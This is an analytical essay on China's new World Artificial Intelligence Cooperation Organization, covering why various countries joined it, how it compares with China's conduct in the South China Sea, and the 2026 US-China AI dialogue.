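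Russia hardly looks like a recipient of Chinese aid. Its deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, said Russia was one of the few countries with its own large language models and that membership would help it promote Russian AI, according to Starr's *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (2026) in the financial magazine The Asset. The Russian business news agency Prime (2026) quotes him as saying that this meant promotion in foreign markets. Maxim Oreshkin, of the Russian president's office, told a meeting in Shanghai that WAICO should avoid becoming "another discussion club" and produce concrete projects with measurable results, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026).

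A bilateral deal with China couldn't offer Russia the chance to sell to WAICO's other members, though Russia would still face Chinese competitors with stronger models. In an index that Starr cites, China ranks second in the world for AI, and only three other WAICO members make the top 30: Malaysia at 24th, Brazil at 25th and Russia at 29th.

On 18 November the broadcaster Vesti (2026) reported that Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, had signed a decree accepting the WAICO agreement and instructing the foreign ministry to notify China. Acceptance normally has the same legal effect as ratification, so Russia appears to be the second country to approve the agreement, after China. One more approval would bring it into force.

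Pakistan's interest in weather warnings is the clearest case of a government wanting something it already had. Bilal Bin Saqib, a minister of state, told Global Times in July that "it would be great for us to have access" to predictions like MAZU's, which could help protect crops. By then, Pakistan's own version of MAZU had been running for about nine months. Saqib chairs the country's regulator for virtual assets, so he may not have known about it, or he may have wanted wider access for farmers. The Global Times report quotes him on MAZU and cooperation with China, but not on WAICO.

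Singapore had an invitation to WAICO but hadn't decided whether to accept it. On 9 September its digital minister told parliament that ASEAN had no position on WAICO or on Pax Silica, which Singapore has joined. The choice would depend on a scheme's objectives, areas of common interest, Singapore's overall interests and how the scheme complemented its existing engagements, according to the digital ministry (MDDI, 2026). Singapore already has a digital policy dialogue with China, so WAICO would offer it little if it only repackaged such contacts.

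In *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses*, Hao Nan (2026) attributes ASEAN countries' choices about WAICO more to their development needs, regulatory priorities and technology partnerships than to a regional split in loyalties. Five of ASEAN's 11 members had signed when he wrote, and seven have now.

### The appeal of a steadier partner

Blablová thinks US policy makes WAICO more attractive. She describes that policy as confusing and quick to change, and mentions brief export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models and reviews of advanced models before release. By comparison, she writes, China "might seem" the more stable and cooperative of the two leading AI powers.

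Foreign users of US models risked losing access to them. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), from the US legal publication Lawfare. The models became available again on 1 July, about two weeks before the WAICO signing. A ministry that had built a service on one of them would have lost access for nearly three weeks, while a ministry running an open-weight Chinese model on its own computers would have been unaffected.

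But China isn't clearly more predictable. In July its officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models, and in October they published draft export controls. In AI Alliance's *Russia Identifies Three Key Areas of Cooperation with China on AI*, Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior executive at the Russian bank Sberbank, says talk of such limits confirmed that building Russian models from scratch was wise. Blablová's "might seem" is a sensible hedge if even a close partner of China sees this as a reason to build its own models.

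In these statements, none of the officials from Indonesia, Russia, Pakistan or Singapore gave American unpredictability as a reason to join WAICO, though they may have had diplomatic reasons not to. Indonesia's behaviour suggests that it wants to keep both China and the US as suppliers, which would make sense if it fully trusts neither. Airlangga said WAICO and Pax Silica were "not necessarily at odds" because they had different priorities, according to Antara News' *Indonesia sees room for both China and US AI initiatives* (2026). Indonesia was still in talks about Pax Silica and had signed a trade agreement with the US in February that covers data flows and cybersecurity.

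The US may not let Indonesia combine WAICO with Pax Silica. The draft State Department letter that leaked in August warned countries against combining Pax Silica with conflicting initiatives. If Washington enforced that warning, Indonesia would have to choose between the two, and the threat itself might look like another example of the unpredictability Blablová describes.

### Promises of equality

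For many members, it may not matter whether WAICO's programmes are new, since a country that needs flood warnings can benefit from an old programme under a new name. DigiChina editor Johanna Costigan says policymakers in Washington aren't the target audience, and describes Beijing as recruiting friends from "the far larger rest" of the world outside the West.

Costigan finds the same appeal in two documents that Chinese agencies published around the conference. In its action plan, the planning agency promises scientific public goods for the Global South, and the internet regulator's initiative on AI agents has a section on respecting different models of governance. But she thinks nothing in either document will convince anyone that China would put these promises ahead of its own political preferences.

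Costigan gives the example of Taiwan, which is developing a language model based on Taiwanese government data, ethnic minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to depend less on mainland models. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting this, despite its calls for respect for other cultures.

She is probably right, but Taiwan is an extreme case. Beijing claims the island as part of China, so it sees the project as a challenge to its sovereignty. It has no similar reason to object to an Ethiopian model in Amharic. A harder test would be a WAICO member asking a Chinese company to help adapt a model that discussed Taiwan freely.

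### Graylin's case for taking part

Graylin calls WAICO "an infrastructure-and-capacity initiative aimed at the Global South", which is close to Blablová's description. He gives two readings of its overlap with the UN's work. In the competitive one, China wants to set standards and make countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. In the complementary one, WAICO offers much the same help as the UN's proposed Global Fund for AI, so the two could work together.

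Graylin thinks the competitive reading is right about China's intent and the complementary reading is right about WAICO's substance. In a publication with colleagues, he therefore recommends that Western governments engage with WAICO, because a boycott would leave China to lead on something developing countries want. Western governments could become observers, help design WAICO's standards for evaluating AI and connect its programmes to the UN fund.

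His advice would be more useful if WAICO ran its own projects. If Blablová is right and most of the work stays between China and each partner, an Australian official observing in Shanghai would see little of it. The official could attend every Council meeting without learning about, for example, a Chinese cloud company's contract with a ministry in Senegal.

Graylin planned to watch for WAICO's first substantive work programme and for a request for observer status from any OECD member. There was no public sign of either by early December. Nobody can become an observer yet, because the Council that would admit them doesn't exist.

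## Semafor's comparison with China's conduct in the South China Sea

In his Semafor column *China's maritime playbook for AI* (4 August 2026), Andy Browne argues that China's treatment of its neighbours at sea is a reason to doubt its promises about AI. China rejected a 2016 ruling that much of its conduct in the South China Sea was unlawful, and it still uses force against Philippine boats there. The column discusses Xi's appeal to developing countries at the Shanghai conference but doesn't mention WAICO, so applying its argument to WAICO is an inference. The comparison gives members a good reason to ask what China would do if WAICO's Council voted against it. It is weaker evidence about whether China will share its AI. Three countries with rival claims in the sea have still signed the WAICO agreement.

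### Browne's argument

Browne, Semafor's China editor, contrasts China's treatment of the Philippines in July 2026 with its diplomacy in Shanghai. A Chinese coast guard vessel fired water cannon at Philippine boats taking fuel to fishermen, and sailors from the two countries fought with batons and oars near a disputed reef. The China Daily, a state newspaper, posted an AI-generated video that showed the Philippines as a monkey under American and Japanese control. Meanwhile, Xi was in Shanghai courting developing countries as part of China's bid to lead on AI.

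The argument runs roughly like this:

1. China joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, whose rules apply to strong and weak states alike.
2. When a tribunal ruled against China under that treaty, China rejected the ruling and put more pressure on its smaller neighbours.
3. China has also shown little desire to share the sea's resources. It blocks its neighbours' search for oil and gas, for example, and enforces seasonal fishing bans.
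4. Its offer of AI as a "public good" therefore deserves doubt.
5. The likelier aim is to supply open models to a coalition of emerging economies and make them dependent on Chinese technology.

The argument extends easily to WAICO, because Xi said in 2025 that the new body would supply "public goods on AI". But all of Browne's detailed evidence concerns the South China Sea, and he gives no example of a country that has become dependent on Chinese AI. His claim about China's aim therefore needs other support, such as evidence on the cost of replacing a model once a ministry has built its services on it.

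### What the tribunal decided

The convention gives a coastal state rights to the fish, oil and gas in an exclusive economic zone of up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. Wolters Kluwer's *Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal issues landmark interpretation of UNCLOS* explains that every country that joins also accepts compulsory procedures for settling disputes. The Philippines used those procedures to bring a case against China in January 2013. For the column, Browne interviewed Paul Reichler, an American who was one of the Philippines' lawyers in the case.

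Five arbitrators in The Hague ruled unanimously in the South China Sea arbitration on 12 July 2016. The table is based on the Permanent Court of Arbitration's press release, *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016). The "nine-dash line" on Chinese maps encloses most of the South China Sea.

| Question | Decision |
|---|---|
| Does China have historic rights to resources throughout the area inside the nine-dash line? | No. The convention ended any such rights where they conflict with exclusive economic zones. |
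| Can any of the Spratly Islands generate an exclusive economic zone? | No |
| Did China violate Philippine rights in the Philippines' own zone? | Yes. It interfered with fishing and oil exploration, built artificial islands and failed to stop Chinese fishermen from working there. |
| Could China keep Philippine fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal? | No. Fishermen from both countries have traditional rights there. |
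| Did China's island-building damage coral reefs? | Yes, severely |
| Was China's conduct in the stand-off at Second Thomas Shoal lawful? | No decision, because the dispute involved military activities |
| Who owns the islands, and where does the sea boundary run? | No decision, because the tribunal had no power to rule on either |

China refused to take part. It argued that the case was really about who owned the islands, which the convention doesn't cover, and that the two countries had agreed to settle their disputes by negotiation. It also said that the case was part of a dispute over a sea boundary, and China had formally exempted such disputes from compulsory settlement.

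These objections had some substance, since the tribunal agreed that it couldn't decide ownership or boundaries. But under the convention, the tribunal decides whether it has jurisdiction, a country can't stop a case by staying away, and the award is binding. When China's foreign ministry called the award "nothing but a scrap of paper", it rejected both a result it disliked and a procedure that China had accepted by joining the treaty. The case is therefore relevant to any organisation that China joins, including one it founded.

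### Reichler's counterpoint

Reichler is worried too, and told Browne that the great powers, including China and the United States, are acting with impunity. But he sees grounds for optimism because small and medium-sized countries are bringing more international cases, on subjects from genocide to environmental harm. He says China generally tries to justify its actions under the laws it violates, even if that means "twisting themselves into knots", because its soft power depends partly on appearing to respect the law.

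If Reichler is right, WAICO's members have some leverage. China has promised them an organisation based on equality and consultation, so ignoring a Council decision in WAICO's first years would embarrass China in front of the governments it is trying to attract.

Concern for legal appearances can also serve the more ambitious purpose of changing the law. *Turning the tide* (Dutton, 2026) describes how China combines a campaign to do this with pressure at sea. In June, a think tank under China's natural resources ministry called for "reform and improvement" of maritime law and appealed to developing countries for support. *Rule by Law* (Kardon, 2023) instead argues that China leaves the maritime rules as they are and gradually changes the international environment in which they take effect.

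Scarborough Shoal is a current example. On 1 August, CRI's *Altri Paesi firmano l'Accordo sull'istituzione dell'Organizzazione mondiale per la cooperazione sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) announced the second round of WAICO signatures. The same Italian-language news page carried a headline about China's new rules for managing a national nature reserve at the shoal. Nature reserves are a legal and respectable way to manage land and sea, but running one at the shoal implies that China has the right to do so, which the Philippines disputes.

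Dutton thinks China's campaign will succeed globally only if it offers a consistent and fair vision of maritime law that other countries are free to copy. WAICO's members could hold China to the same standard. If the Council recommended a safety test for AI models, members could check whether Chinese companies had to pass it at home, and whether China would accept a test that its own models failed.

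### How well the comparison fits AI

China's refusal to share oil is weak evidence of whether it will share AI. A reef or an oil field is worth more to China if nobody else has it, but an open-weight model isn't, because Malaysia can run a copy without leaving less for Brunei or China. Chinese companies may even gain from wide use, through cloud contracts and a larger community of developers. China may well share AI generously out of self-interest, which is close to what Browne expects.

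Coercion also works differently. A Philippine fisherman can't choose to avoid the Chinese coast guard, but a health ministry can decline a Chinese model, and its government can leave WAICO with a year's notice. Dependence could make the technology hard to give up, but that isn't physical force like the coast guard's water cannons. The closest equivalent would be a threat to withhold updates or cloud services during a political dispute, and Browne doesn't report one.

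The comparison works best on the question of whether a strong state will accept limits from a group of weaker ones. WAICO has fewer ways to impose limits than the law of the sea, and it doesn't appear to have a tribunal of its own. But WAICO's treaty gives the Council authority over the organization's own affairs, and China has no veto.

If a Chinese cloud company offered WAICO money for training courses and the Council turned it down, China could accept the decision, or it could invite the same officials to the same courses in Shanghai and pay for them directly, without breaking any rule. A member looking for open defiance like that of 2016 would miss this evasion.

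The United States has also rejected an international ruling against it, in a case the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. Reichler was one of the lawyers for Nicaragua, which won the case. The United States has also never ratified the law of the sea convention. A small country that ruled out AI partners on these grounds would have to rule out both leading suppliers, China and the United States. China's record at sea is a reason for members to insist on safeguards, such as keeping copies of model weights, but it doesn't make the United States the safer choice.

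### The neighbours that signed

Malaysia, Brunei and Vietnam signed the WAICO agreement despite having claims in the South China Sea that conflict with China's. The Philippines hasn't signed.

Vietnam had recent reasons for caution. In July Wu Shicun, an adviser to China's foreign ministry, named Vietnam and the Philippines as rivals joining forces against China, and said China would become more "proactive" at sea. According to Dutton, a Chinese court has also prosecuted ten people who went to the disputed Paracel Islands to assert a right to fish. The court said only that they came from a neighbouring country, but Dutton thinks it was most likely Vietnam.

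None of the three governments appears to have explained publicly why it signed, so their motives have to be inferred from their other actions. Vietnam already wanted Chinese help with AI. VietNamNet's *China's Guangxi fosters AI cooperation with Vietnamese localities* reports that Vietnam's leader, To Lam, asked for closer cooperation with the neighbouring Chinese region of Guangxi during a visit in April. Vietnam was also working with China's rivals. In May it signed a new cooperation memorandum with Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Two weeks after Vietnam signed the WAICO agreement, the Vietnamese technology company FPT announced a research partnership with Mila, a Canadian AI institute, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam tech giant FPT partners with top AI research institute* (2026).

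Malaysia has a similar mix of partners. Harapan Daily's *Two MoUs to develop digital economy, strengthen AI with China* describes an AI agreement with China's planning agency, exchanged in front of Xi and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. Malaysia also belongs to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary framework that grew out of the G7's work on AI, according to Twentytwo13's *Cooperation with other nations, international bodies allows Malaysia to be involved*. Brunei sent a minister to sign, but little else suggests what it wants.

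Indonesia, whose waters overlap with the nine-dash line, has been more open about its reasons. Its economics minister, Airlangga Hartarto, told ANTARA that he signed under President Prabowo Subianto's instructions to promote economic development. Prabowo had given those instructions at a cabinet meeting three days earlier.

The simplest explanation is that these governments keep their maritime disputes separate from their technology policy. Singapore, which has no claim in the sea, describes its own approach similarly. Its digital ministry, MDDI, says it engages with different countries at different times and for different purposes.

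Dutton cites the analyst Lynn Kuok, who suggests that China's growing power may push its rivals in Southeast Asia to be more "pragmatic" about their disputes. A government that expects to need China's goodwill at sea might sign an AI agreement partly to earn it. No public evidence shows that Vietnam, Malaysia or Brunei did this, but they would be unlikely to admit it.

Neither explanation requires these governments to trust China much. They have given up almost nothing by signing so far, so their signatures don't refute Browne's argument that China doesn't deserve trust. Nor does Browne claim that nobody will join WAICO. The signatures do show that a country with first-hand experience of China's conduct at sea can still see some use in the organization.

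### The forecast about US-China talks

Browne also predicted that rivalry would limit the success of the AI talks that the United States and China planned for September. He wrote that there was "no prospect" of anything like arms control for powerful models, and argued that China would see such an agreement as an attempt to contain it.

The two governments held their first AI dialogue under the Trump administration during trade talks in September, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026). On 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, they announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) said the two sides would hold the next exchange in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.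 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would count. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November dialogue to include sharing methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S.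 relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI security risks and for AI to stay under human control.

Browne's forecast has held up so far. The military commitment covers how the two countries use AI but not how powerful their models may become, and neither government has described a way to check compliance. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips remained unresolved. Still, an incident channel and a shared position on military decisions are more than Browne's gloomy tone might have led readers to expect.

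His prediction has held up better than his explanation. In Shenzhen it was Trump who spoke against global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China might also have refused an arms-control deal, but because of the United States, it didn't have to. Anyone who followed the dispute over chips could have made the same prediction without the South China Sea comparison, so the prediction's success adds little support for that comparison.

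According to Asia Times, some Chinese commentators connected the talks to WAICO more directly, claiming that Washington wanted a dialogue because China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai. But Trump and Xi had already agreed at their May summit to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). That was two months before anyone signed the WAICO agreement, so the dates don't fit the commentators' claim well.

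Small countries are not part of the US-China dialogue, although an AI incident serious enough to be raised there could easily affect them. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally. Guo answered that the UN should remain the main channel. He does not mention WAICO in the reply as quoted in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).
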